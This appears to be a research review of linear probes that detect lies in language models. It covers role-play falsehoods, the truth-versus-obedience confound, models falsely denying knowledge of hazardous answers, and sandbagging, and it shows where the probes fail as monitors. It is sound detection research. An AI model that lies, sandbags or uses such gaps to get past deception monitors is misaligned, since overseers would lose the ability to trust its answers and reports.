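Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on falsehoods that models had written in character. They gave three models 15 roles, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Harry Potter wizard, and asked questions where the character's view conflicts with the facts. Each model also answered as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 responses after human review.

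This form of the test is too easy because every false answer follows a role prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe that detects the role would score perfectly. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the role prompt. The model still wrote the false answer there, but the true answer was now supplied text.

Another test used supplied answers to distinguish truth from instruction-following. In one example, the instruction is to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the test compares "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table shows AUROC for selected probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

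| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the role prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Plain statements, read at the end-of-turn marker | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements in a chat template, end-of-turn marker | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
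| Scenarios with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| New probe: templated statements plus questions with forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

For the plain-statement probe, the reading position mattered much more than the template. Reading from the marker that ends the assistant's turn raised the probe's AUROC from 0.628 to 0.900, and once it read from there, adding the template to its training data made almost no difference. But the model produces this marker only after finishing its answer, so the improvement doesn't help a monitor that has to flag falsehoods during generation.

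The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, a version of the one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, scored below chance when both answers came after the role prompt. Its AUROC was 0.819 when the same answers came after the ordinary assistant prompt, so the use of supplied text doesn't by itself explain the failure. Under the role prompt, the true answer disobeys the instructions and the model assigns it a lower probability than the false one, so a probe that relies on either property will rank the false answer as more truthful.

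The new probe's training data separate truth from obedience. They include questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" after an instruction to always answer "No". The researchers supply both answers and label "Yes" as honest. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this training makes the probe's perfect score on the obedience test unsurprising. Its average of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the role-play average was 0.900, and the score for the wizard was only 0.693.

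### Lies and honest answers with the same words

Some lies are word for word the same as honest answers. In one part of Liars' Bench, a set of lies and honest responses that models wrote, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The benchmark's probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, had an AUROC of 0.12 on this part for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Al Zami and colleagues found that a similar probe at the middle layer ranked these responses well, but it caught none of the lies with a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests.

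A high AUROC is also weak evidence here. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a response contains a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only responses with the same wording.

They also built a detector for whether the model knows the answer. They wrote the same denials of knowledge after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This knowledge direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third. It also worked on denials the models had written themselves. Building it requires no examples of lies, but does require knowing in advance that the lies will be denials of knowledge.

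### Missing signal or badly fitted probe?

There is good evidence that many of these failures come from how researchers fitted the probes. Jayabahu, Ying and colleagues, and von Klinski and colleagues all recovered a strong linear signal by adding training examples in which truth doesn't coincide with the features that usually accompany it.

Restricting a probe to a few directions in the model's activations can sometimes recover part of the signal without labelled examples of the new lies. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* uses principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and had a language model choose those that seemed to represent deception in general. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe's score and the study's upper reference score for insider trading, but only 25%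 for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports better transfer, using directions found by having the model play harmful and harmless characters.

The opposing argument is that a probe is unreliable if its users can't tell beforehand whether they have fitted it correctly. Ying and colleagues can predict almost exactly how well a probe will transfer, using a weighted similarity between two probe directions w_A and w_B:

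cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so directions in which those activations barely vary have little effect on the similarity. This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. But w_B comes from a probe trained on the new kind of lie, so anyone who can calculate the similarity already has the labelled lies needed to train a better probe.

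Passing tests for known confusions doesn't show that a probe is reliable either. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on the obedience test and on two similar tests for probability and a character's beliefs, but it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role prompt. Something other than these confusions must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what it was.

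Poor fitting explains many of the failures, but that doesn't make a probe safe to rely on against lies its developers haven't anticipated. Even when the signal survives in the activations, a probe may miss many lies at a usable threshold. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.
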